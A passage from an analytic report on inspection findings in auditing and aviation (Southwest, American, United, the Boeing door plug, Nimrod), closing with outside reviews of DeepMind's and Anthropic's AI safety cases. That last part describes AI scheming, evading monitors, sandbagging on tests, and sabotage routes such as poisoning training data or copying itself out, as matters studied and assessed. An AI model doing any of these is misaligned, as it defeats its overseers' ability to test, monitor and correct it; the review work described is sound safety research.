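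An auditor's distance from a client may matter most when the auditor is busy. Hadjigavriel, Hansen and Vazquez, in *Distracted Auditors*, studied years in which a lawsuit unrelated to accounting drew auditors' attention to one client. Restatements rose among clients in a different city from the audit office, but not among those in the same city. Auditors may find it easier to keep up with nearby clients without making a special effort.

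Firms can preserve some context by keeping the same people on an audit. ICAEW says a service centre can either give each task to the next available employee, through a ticketing system, or assign a named person to the audit team. The PCAOB thought that having the same centre staff return each year may have improved quality. Appointing a coordinator is less certain to help, since *Managing the offshoring of audit work* (2022) found that formal coordinating roles at a Big Four firm could widen the gap between local and offshore auditors.

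### Learning to review by doing the work

Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, tested whether doing a task helps someone review it later. Her analysis covers 67 accounting master's students. Some first prepared tests of an invented company's investments, while others reviewed completed versions of the same tests. All then reviewed a second company's file, in which Carrasco had planted eight errors.

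Five errors were mechanical, such as a missing signature or a correction with its debit and credit reversed. Three were conceptual, such as classifying a bond wrongly or signing off a year-end valuation that nobody had tested. Half the groups worked alone. The others shared a room with a woman playing an audit manager, and they knew she would not review their work.

| First task | Manager present | Mechanical errors found, out of 5 | Conceptual errors found, out of 3 |
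|---|---|---|---|
| Review | No | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Review | Yes | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Prepare | No | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prepare | Yes | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Preparing the tests helped students find mechanical errors, but only when the manager was in the room. It didn't help with conceptual errors, where the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. Even the best group missed most of the errors Carrasco had planted. One practice task is a poor substitute for a year of testing real accounts, so the experiment gives limited support to the idea that reviewers need to have done the work. It also suggests that practice may do little for juniors whose managers are never in the room.

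Distance can also affect what reviewers teach. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors reviewed a work paper by Sam, an invented colleague who had looked for bills that a client had failed to record. The researchers told some seniors that Sam worked in their office and others that he worked abroad, and varied whether he was likely to return to the audit the next year. Two experienced former auditors then rated how much each senior's comments would help Sam develop.

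Reviewers felt closer to Sam when he was local, and those who felt closer to him tended to coach him more. Reviewers also coached him more when they expected to benefit from his return. A low-rated comment told him to check his documents more carefully because there were at least three mistakes, while higher-rated comments asked him to think about when goods had arrived or whether the client had recorded a cost elsewhere.

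Reviewers who coached more also found more of the three planted errors, though they took longer. This doesn't prove that coaching helped them find errors, because the researchers randomly assigned Sam's location and likely return but not the amount of coaching. Careful reviewers may both coach more and find more errors, and finding an error also gives a reviewer more to teach. The researchers tested statistically whether finding errors led to more coaching and found no support for it, but the test depends on their model of how the measures affect one another.

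Seniors with more general audit experience found more errors, but those who had previously reviewed this particular kind of test found fewer, which complicates the case for context. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason. A reviewer who knows a task well may be better at seeing what is missing, but she may also think she doesn't need to look closely.

### Juniors who never test cash

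New auditors traditionally start by checking a client's cash balances. One person told the PCAOB, "Our staff now will never see cash testing, as it is done offshore", and expected the effects to appear when those staff became managers. Others feared that juniors would struggle to review basic work they had never learned to do. At one firm, managers and partners were already doing work that juniors used to do, which removed a level of review. The interviewees raised this while discussing remote work, so offshoring may not be the cause.

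Earlier research that Carrasco cites gives the worry some support. Junior staff were better than seniors at finding mechanical errors in work papers, and seniors were better than managers. People who have done the tests recently may remember how they go wrong. Managers may also pay less attention to details they expect someone else to check.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds. A junior who no longer copies figures from bank letters could use the time to learn to question a forecast, if the firm gives her that work and someone to learn from. Firms can also use the centres for training. An Italian firm hired students to work in its centre for about six months between degrees. One American firm sends some of its auditors to its centres and brings centre staff to the United States.

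Sherwood found no lower quality, but that is little reassurance here because this kind of damage would take years to appear. A firm that knows when it moved cash testing abroad could compare managers who trained before the move with those who trained after it. If the later group missed more errors in cash work on similar clients, the firm would have good reason to bring some of the testing back.

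## Official investigations in aviation

Most of the evidence about inspection findings in aviation comes from official investigations, in which government staff or an appointed panel read the files and interview the people involved. This is because fatal airline accidents in the United States are too rare for the methods used in other fields, such as comparing thousands of audits or counting drug recalls and shortages. When a passenger died after an engine failure on a Southwest Airlines flight in April 2018, it was the country's first such death in more than nine years.

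American Airlines and its regional partner fly nearly 6,000 flights a day, or about 2.2 million a year. If the risk of a fatal accident were one in 100 million flights, they would have one about every 46 years. If better inspections halved that risk, the interval would be about 91 years, and nobody could detect the improvement within a career. Comparing audit scores with accident rates across U.S. airlines would not help much, since nearly all of them would have a rate of zero. A worldwide comparison would include more accidents, but countries with poor scores may also have worse airports and older aircraft.

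Gilbert and colleagues surveyed more than 200 sources on safety oversight for the FAA and still listed two basic questions for future research: whether airlines became safer after adopting safety management systems, and how well inspections detect lapses. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA had not properly evaluated its Compliance Program, a five-year-old policy of preferring correction to punishment, and so could not be sure it was working, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *GAO Urges Improved Oversight for FAA Compliance Program*.

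Investigators can trace what happened to particular inspection findings, though they can't measure the effect of inspections on accidents. Two American bodies do most of this tracing. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) examines how well the FAA oversees airlines, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

### Southwest's used aircraft

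Between 2014 and 2018, Southwest added 88 used aircraft to its fleet, 70 of them from airlines in five countries. An aircraft that has flown under another country's rules may have repairs that don't meet American standards. Before it can carry passengers in the United States, someone acting for the FAA, usually a private designee, has to review its records and inspect it. The FAA said the process normally takes three to four weeks per aircraft.

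According to DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), designees approved 71 of the 88 aircraft on the same day that a repair station inspected them. The designees were qualified to judge an aircraft's repair history, but they had not read these aircraft's histories before approving them. They told the inspector general's staff that they had relied on the airline's summaries to meet its timetable.

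FAA inspectors began to notice improper repairs during routine surveillance in 2017. Some of the supporting documents were not in English. The FAA and Southwest agreed on a two-year plan to check all 88 aircraft, and the results depended heavily on how thorough the checks were.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| First steps under the plan | No discrepancies |
| Overnight visual inspections of 32 aircraft | No discrepancies |
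| Full review of the aircraft's paperwork, finished in December 2018 | 360 major repairs that were previously unknown |
| Detailed physical inspections of 39 aircraft by October 2019 | 24 aircraft with undocumented, nonconforming or unverifiable repairs |

The paperwork review found repairs that people looking at the aircraft had missed, which is a good argument for keeping full records and having a competent person read them. The detailed inspections then found improper repairs to fuselage skin and to barriers that keep fuel vapour out of the cabin. The inspector general did not say how many of the 24 aircraft had bad repairs and how many had repairs that lacked documents but might have been sound.

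By the end of April 2019, Southwest had flown those 24 aircraft on more than 150,000 flights. Even if the repairs had raised the risk of a fatal accident to one per million flights, a hundred times the rate in the earlier example, there would have been an 86% chance of completing all those flights without a fatal accident. The FAA could therefore have learned very little about the repairs from a clean safety record.

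The FAA let Southwest keep flying the aircraft during the airline's checks because it accepted Southwest's view that the risk was low. The responsible FAA inspector explained that Southwest had already looked at what it considered the riskiest problems and found nothing more. Forty-nine of the aircraft were still waiting for a detailed inspection in October 2019. After a briefing from the inspector general's staff, the head of the FAA's audit office asked for immediate action, possibly including suspension of the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. The FAA asked Southwest for more risk assessments.

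Letting an airline rank its problems by risk is sensible, since it can't inspect 88 aircraft at once. It becomes dangerous when nobody checks the ranking, and the FAA had given its inspectors no guidance on how to check it. When Southwest proposed what one FAA manager called the biggest change to pilot training in decades, inspectors approved it without asking for the risk assessment, which Southwest had not done.

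The FAA made at least one change that directly affected the aircraft. In April 2018 its local office withdrew Southwest's authority to inspect newly acquired aircraft itself, and FAA staff began taking part in approving each one. But the local inspectors never told the office that supervised the designees about the bad repairs, partly because they had no access to the system for reporting them. That office continued to regard the designees as "the best we have".

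### Bags, weights and a closed investigation

A second case at Southwest shows how a problem can persist after the regulator closes its finding. Pilots need to know their aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Southwest's ground staff counted bags by hand, and a gate agent typed the figures into a computer. In January 2018 the FAA learned that the figures were often wrong.

Southwest agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights and to investigate any weight error above 300 pounds, but FAA inspectors did not ensure that it did. From March 2018 to July 2019, the airline recorded more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds. Between seven and 24 a month were larger than 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000 pounds.

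Southwest had submitted an analysis showing that errors under 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA declined to define accurate data by this threshold, but used it to decide which errors the airline had to report. Southwest reported the larger errors as voluntary disclosures. The FAA should accept such disclosures only if the company stops the violation immediately, which Southwest had not done. The responsible inspector defended the arrangement, saying that the risk was low and that the arrangement reduced the office's administrative burden.

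The same inspector did not believe Southwest had found the true cause of the errors, yet the FAA closed its investigation without penalty. FAA managers thought finding the cause was the airline's job, although inspectors were supposed to help under the agency's guidance. The number of errors was falling by then, so some of the airline's measures may have worked. One FAA official complained to the inspector general's staff that Southwest never seemed to do things the way it had put them on paper.

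### Root causes at American Airlines

DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021) describes a review of 60 randomly sampled FAA compliance actions at American Airlines from fiscal years 2016 to 2020. The sample contained 185 breaches of maintenance requirements. American was supposed to find the cause of each breach and prevent a recurrence. The inspector general's staff judged that 171 of the airline's analyses (92%) had not identified a true root cause, though the FAA had accepted them.

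In 50 of these cases, American gave no cause or merely repeated what had happened. For example, when FAA inspectors found untagged aircraft parts on a paper recycling bin and on top of some lockers, American replied that the parts were on the recycling bin and that it could not determine why. In the other 121 cases, the airline blamed human error. After mechanics overlooked a step on a task card for cabin doors, for instance, it gave the root cause as "complacency of the Supervisor".

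When mechanics recorded excessive pressure in hot tyres, American Airlines investigated and found that their manual did not clearly state that hot tyres may exceed the normal maximum. Correcting that passage would help every mechanic who uses the manual, whereas reprimanding a supervisor affects one person for a while.

The 92% figure reflects a strict standard, however. The FAA's guidance against naming human error as a root cause dates from October 2020, after all the sampled cases. If human error had been an acceptable answer, only 50 of the 185 analyses, or 27%, would have failed. Until mid-2018 the FAA did not require American to write its analyses down. American and the FAA both said they had discussed the causes, but neither could produce a record of these conversations. Some of the missing analyses may therefore have taken place, but nobody can tell how good they were.

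American proposed 394 corrective actions for the 185 breaches, and FAA inspectors accepted all of them. They closed 20 before the airline could have carried them out. In one case from 2018, an inspector wrote that the FAA had validated American's corrections, although under the airline's plan, eight of the 19 would take up to five and a half months more. In another, the FAA closed the matter a day after American replied and wrote that it had verified the corrections, even though one was not due for another month.

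In these cases the regulator, rather than the airline, recorded work that nobody had done. They made up only 5% of the actions, but American may not have completed all the others, since FAA rules did not require inspectors to check the work before closing a case. Inspectors were supposed to keep a follow-up inspection open in a separate database, but when the inspector general's staff asked to see these follow-ups, inspectors could not identify them.

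American also had to rate the risk of each breach by considering what would have happened if it had continued. One mechanic had recorded tyre pressures without ever using a gauge. The airline wrote that its tyre gauges would not have been tracked as its manual required, and it rated the risk very low. For a missed engine leak check, it wrote that the task card would still lack a signature stamp. Neither answer mentioned a burst tyre or a leaking engine. The airline had treated failures in the work as failures in the records, which made them look harmless.

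The category American Airlines assigned to a problem affected how senior a manager had to deal with it. One aircraft flew for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. The airline's choice of category produced a moderate rating, which a director could approve. If the airline had classed the fault as an airworthiness problem, the rating could have been high enough to require a vice president's approval.

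### How many findings an inspector makes

The FAA also inspected American's safety management system three times within about 15 months. In January 2020, a single inspector worked through a checklist of 21 questions and found a problem under one. In late 2020, an inspector answered six broad questions for a national review and found no problems. Over roughly the same months, a team of six used the original 21-question checklist and found problems under 19 of the questions, which led to 27 findings.

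The airline can hardly have deteriorated that much in a year, and the national review overlapped with the team's inspection. The team members divided the system between them and interpreted the checklist's questions broadly so that they could examine particular cases. They also reopened some breaches that the local office had closed and found that the files had too little detail to justify the closures. A regulator that counted findings would have concluded from the first two inspections that American's system was working well. Liu and Matsuno's formula for audit deficiencies gives the same reason to be cautious about counts of findings.

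### Inspections from a distance at United

The inspector general's February 2026 report on United Airlines describes an FAA office with too few people to inspect properly. A third of the office's positions were vacant as of July 2025. It missed eight of 22 required inspections of United's essential repair stations in fiscal year 2023 and 13 of 22 the next year, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*. Two inspectors covered work on more than 2,000 engines, as the International Federation of Airworthiness noted, and one was due to retire.

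Under FAA policy, inspectors should postpone a visit if they can't make it in person, but Fortune (2026) reported that managers told them to inspect remotely instead. Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026) reported that in nearly half of the 33 remote inspections the inspector general's staff reviewed, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable".

The FAA defended remote inspections as a way to keep up surveillance when resources are short. A partial inspection may well be better than a long delay if the agency treats it as partial and completes the rest later. But the FAA still recorded an inspection when the inspector could answer only half the questions, and it did not properly allow for such gaps when it assessed United's risk.

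Inspectors also had trouble judging the root causes of United's maintenance problems, because they could not easily see the airline's safety data. United would show them extracts in a video meeting, where they could take notes but not screenshots. They could also view the records under supervision at a United building, but could not take copies away. Airlines worry that anything they hand over might become public under freedom of information law. Some inspectors did not know they had the right to request the data.

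None of this proves that United's maintenance was poor. Shepardson reported for Reuters that an FAA review completed in October 2024 found no significant safety issues at the airline. That finding is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers could see the work, and the inspector general's evidence on staffing and access suggests that FAA inspectors often couldn't.

In 2025, the DOT inspector general reported related problems at SkyWest, a regional airline. The report said the FAA had failed for more than four years to resolve concerns about how SkyWest returned aircraft to service remotely after maintenance. Managers told inspectors to handle breaches with a kind of letter that FAA guidance did not provide for, and inspectors did not always notice when a breach recurred. Informal letters can be quicker than formal compliance actions, but they probably make repeat breaches harder to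 spot.

The FAA is the inspected organisation in these reports, and it has been slow to act on findings about its own work. It agreed with all 11 recommendations in the Southwest report and at least partly with all seven in the American Airlines report. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported that six years after the Southwest audit, the agency still had not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 on reviewing airlines' safety systems and data.

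### The missing record at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline doesn't need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage in Kansas and sent it by rail to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Inspectors there found badly installed rivets, and workers had to remove the door plug to reach them. Nobody put back the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from moving upwards. According to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*, any one of them would have kept it in place.

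Boeing's rules required workers to create a removal record whenever they took out an installed part. The record was meant to ensure that somebody replaced the bolts and other hardware afterwards. In this case no one created it. The next people to work on the aircraft had no record that anyone had opened the plug, and a closed plug without bolts can look finished. Boeing had also failed to document who did the work, so it could not simply look up whom to ask about what went wrong.

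This is the best argument for documentation in any of these cases. A memo written for an audit inspector describes work that is already over, but a removal record affects what happens next. Someone who knows about the removal has to write it at the time, so that another person knows what to do. If a clerk had filled in the form a month later, the file would have been complete but the aircraft would still have had no bolts. A timely record would have given someone a reason to check the work, though it would not have guaranteed a safe repair, since a worker could still have signed it off without looking.

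Boeing's instruction for removing parts made such records less likely. The NTSB's *DCA24MA063 Board Meeting Summary* (2025) found that the instruction lacked the clarity, conciseness and ease of use that factory workers needed. Boeing had known for at least ten years about trouble complying with it. The company had taken corrective actions and the FAA had accepted them, which resolved the findings under the FAA's procedures, but workers still struggled to follow the instruction.

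The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. In its final report, the NTSB also criticised the company's response to a decline in its workforce's experience. An experienced mechanic may remember when a removal needs a record, but a new one depends on training and written instructions. Some technicians in McDonald and colleagues' survey had also found steps unclear.

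The board named the FAA's surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because they "failed to adequately identify and ensure" that Boeing fixed its repeated problems with parts removal. It said that auditors who saw similar lapses over several years should have recognised a pattern, but did not suggest that the FAA should have caught the lapse on this particular aircraft. The FAA told CBS News that it had fundamentally changed its oversight of Boeing since the accident.

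### Procedures that employees did not understand

In 2020, more than three years before the door plug came off, Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read more than 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Its report to the FAA, published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

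The panel found that Boeing had repeatedly revised the manual for its safety management system. According to the chair's statement for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, employees did not thoroughly understand the procedures. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that constant changes to safety training and procedures had confused them. Some employees who checked aircraft also doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation.

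An employee who learns a procedure in March and receives a new version in June has to spend time working out what changed, and may keep using the old one, even if each revision was an improvement on paper. The audit firms' templates caused similar fatigue, though a confused auditor is less likely to cause a defect in an aircraft. The panel did not measure how much the revisions affected the quality of the aircraft, and its task did not include investigating particular incidents.

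In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each one. If Boeing responds to many of them with more procedures, it could add to the confusion the panel described. The FAA can easily count completed recommendations, but the count won't show whether employees understand the new procedures, so the FAA would also need to ask them.

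In *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB found that Boeing's voluntary safety management system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified and reduced risks in advance. The system had no formal FAA oversight. Boeing delivered the aircraft with four bolts missing even though it had a safety management system, a manual for it and an instruction on parts removal.

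### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known investigation of paperwork in aviation is the British one into the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force plane. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire went back as far as 1969.

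Since 2002, British rules had required a safety case for every military aircraft type, to identify serious hazards and show how the operator controlled them. The Nimrod had one when it crashed. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash.

According to the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. BAE Systems' predecessors had designed and modified the aircraft. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books.

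BAE Systems listed the hot pipe as a hazard but did not properly assess it. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including this one. At the handover meetings, its representatives gave the impression that they had finished and did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person and did not read the company's reports carefully. The team then rated the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of the reports.

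Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who held this belief had little reason to search for hazards, and the safety case became, in his words, "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". Their reasoning had the same weakness as judging Southwest's used aircraft safe because none had crashed.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave stressed more strongly that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also said the ministry had outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturers. His own review gives a more complicated account, in which the ministry's team labelled the fire risk tolerable.

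The Nimrod case gives only partial support to the idea that staff who know little about the work cause bad paperwork. BAE Systems knew the design, but it lacked the knowledge of crews and mechanics who dealt with fuel leaks and might have pointed out how often fuel escaped. But a careful reader of the reports could have seen, without having flown a Nimrod, that a large share of the hazards were still open.

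Haddon-Cave found more extreme examples among military safety cases in general. The ministry routinely paid outside consultants to prepare them, even though the consultants had little practical knowledge of the equipment and might never have seen it. In some consulting firms, secretaries had prepared the safety cases. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. Others had made similar complaints about British railways during Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, including a former inspector of railways who said that auditors had followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

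Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that the equipment was safe. He also wanted them to be short, to give risks attention in proportion to their seriousness, and to be written in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as he noted in a statement that December. A later military manual, MAA's *MASSC*, keeps safety cases and explains the mistakes made in the Nimrod one. AI developers have since adopted safety cases too.

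### What investigations after failures leave out

Most of these investigations began because of a complaint, a run of incidents or a crash. They are good at showing how a finding can be recorded as closed while the fault remains, since investigators can follow one file from start to finish and question the people who signed it. They can't show how often that happens, because no one opens an inquiry when an inspection improves safety, as when an FAA inspector notices a faulty jack and gets a workshop to replace it.

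In the door plug case, for example, investigators know that a removal record was missing before the accident. To estimate how much such records reduce the danger, they would also need to know how often Boeing's workers removed parts without a record and replaced everything correctly, and how often they left something out despite having a record. If workers often skipped the record and almost always replaced the bolts, a missing record would be a weaker warning than it seems after the accident.

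Hindsight also makes the decisive document easy to pick out. The Nimrod's hot pipe was one of many open hazards, and people knew it mattered most only after the fire. Haddon-Cave's claim that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, but it assumes that the ministry would have acted on the warning in time while it was cutting costs and reorganising. His criticism of the unfinished work does not depend on hindsight, because anyone could have seen the open hazards in 2004.

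The American Airlines sample avoids some of this bias because the inspector general's staff drew the cases at random. It still covers only one airline, which the staff examined after members of Congress raised concerns, and they judged the replies in the files without checking whether maintenance had improved. Southwest's detailed inspections came closer to measuring the work itself, because mechanics opened up the aircraft and looked at the repairs. But those inspections took place because FAA inspectors on routine surveillance had noticed a problem.

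## What outside reviews of AI safety cases have found

AI companies have begun to write safety cases, like the one that failed on the Nimrod, to argue that their models are acceptably safe. Outside reviewers have examined several since 2025. Their criticisms work much like inspection findings, because a developer can answer them by running a new test or rewriting a paragraph. But the reviewers could not punish anyone and could examine only what developers chose to publish or share.

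### How DeepMind argued that its model could not scheme

A model schemes if it secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough at scheming to do severe harm this way, even if its aims were bad. They did not try to prove that its aims were good, which would be much harder.

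Safety engineers often set out such a case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is about the whole system. Arguments break it into smaller claims, and evidence such as a test result supports each of the smallest ones. DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend. Two smaller claims support it:

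- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled people) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both are true, the top claim follows. To support the claim that severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind cited earlier research and compared the model with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company.

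DeepMind based its claim that Gemini lacked an ability on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then hide what it had done. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Most of the awareness tests required the model to infer that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file.

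Developers write these cases themselves. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the AI company's own models. Four people wrote the main text, and two others wrote an internal review. A developer's own staff usually know the system well, unlike the consultants who wrote some British military safety cases, but their employer also wants to use and sell that system.

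Access to the evidence varies by company. DeepMind published its tests but not the details of how its staff oversee the model. Anthropic publishes a redacted report and shares a fuller version with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### The review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six people examined the case for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, had developed with John Rushby. It requires enough confidence in a conclusion that no credible doubt remains that could change it. Reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. The developer must then answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

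Some of the reviewers' concerns were about presentation, and DeepMind could fix these without running another test. DeepMind's text discussed severe harm from scheming, but its top claim covered severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also objected that DeepMind had attached test results to claims without explaining why the results supported those claims.

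Other gaps were missing definitions that affected the substance of the safety case. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If employees across Google used the model, it might help to change software that billions of people use. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its memory, its tools and the software that directs it. They wrote their own description of a deployed system, which had eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model.

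The other components can supply what the language model lacks. Barrett and colleagues imagine an engineer who gives a coding assistant access to systems close to live services. The assistant changes settings and submits them with a plausible summary, a colleague approves the change, and a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines goes down. The assistant can cause this harm without stealth or situational awareness because the engineer gave it access and the colleague missed the problem.

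The reviewers also criticized the comparison with human employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents, and neither required exceptional stealth. They show that ordinary oversight can fail, though Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming than about harm in general, because nobody was trying to avoid detection.

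### How much the tests proved

To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. Suppose that a model without top human-level stealth fails a test 95% of the time and a model with it fails 20% of the time. A failure is then almost five times as likely from a model without the ability. But a stealthy model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging raised its failure rate to 80%, a failure would be only about 1.2 times as likely from a model without the ability, and so would be very weak evidence.

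DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini could be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests, but according to the reviewers it did nothing to rule this out. The reviewers graded the evidence in words rather than numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use.

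Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured much the same thing, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. All but a few of them took place in a single session, although a model with memory may learn about its surroundings gradually. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In another test, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim.

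The reviewers also argued that no set of behavioural tests could be enough. In other industries, engineers may have to show that a dangerous failure has a probability of about one in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, DeepMind would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. This objection applies to every current AI model, so it is more a criticism of testing than of DeepMind. The reviewers wanted other evidence alongside the tests, such as proof that the company controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering and gives someone the authority to stop a release.

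The reviewers' standard may have been too strict for DeepMind's safety case. They judged it as support for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. A research paper doesn't need a complete list of hazards. However, DeepMind cited the case in its public description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave readers some reason to treat it as more than research.

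It is also unclear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Before starting the structured analysis, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the concerns in the final paper, and the reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. Experience may therefore have mattered more than the method. The two people who weighed the test evidence found that the exercise made them think harder but its output was not directly useful.

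### What the reviewers could not see, and what they recommended

The reviewers did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis, its description of the deployed system or the details of its oversight, if those documents existed. They spent much of their time building substitutes. They wrote that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material before going further.

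Outside reviewers recommended that developers say which decision a case supports, define the system and its users, give reasons for their test thresholds and state when the case expires. They also recommended that developers give reviewers logs and examples of failures, and preferably let them run their own tests. Many of their other recommendations were for documents, such as a hazard log, a verification plan and an assessment of the remaining risk. A developer could produce all three without learning anything new, whereas logs from real use and independent tests might reveal a problem its staff had missed.

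Barrett and colleagues also want the company listed as the author of a case that supports a release, because it takes responsibility for the decision and named employees may find criticism uncomfortable. FDA, by contrast, asks a drug company to say who prepared its reply to a Form 483. A case without named authors might get franker criticism, but reviewers would find it harder to tell whether the people who wrote it knew the work.

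DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. The published review reports no change to the case or to DeepMind's practice. A revision might have had limited value by the time the review came out, eleven months after the case, because the case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months.

### METR's questions to Anthropic

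METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The first concerned the risk of sabotage by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic considered nine ways a model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as weakening safety research, poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself outside the company. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

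METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had more access than DeepMind's reviewers. It read an unredacted draft, sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked follow-up questions.

| What METR asked about | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the systems that monitor its models | Shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model | Shared evidence |
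| How much more computing went into training the new models | Shared estimates, which METR could not verify, and mentioned in the public report that it had done so |
| Whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | Investigated again, found that its first answer might be wrong and revised the report |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle | Answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

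The question about written reasoning had the most important result. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may stop writing them down without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that it might not have been negligible.

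METR's question therefore led Anthropic to correct what it believed about its own model. It may also have affected later models, since Anthropic proposed steps to reduce the pressure in future, and METR called those steps promising. This is better evidence of substantive change than a revised report alone, though METR did not establish that the steps worked.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview does little to rule out a mistake that many employees share.

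An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR gave only totals for the draft, so readers can't tell how many issues disappeared because Anthropic did new work and how many because it explained itself better.

### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

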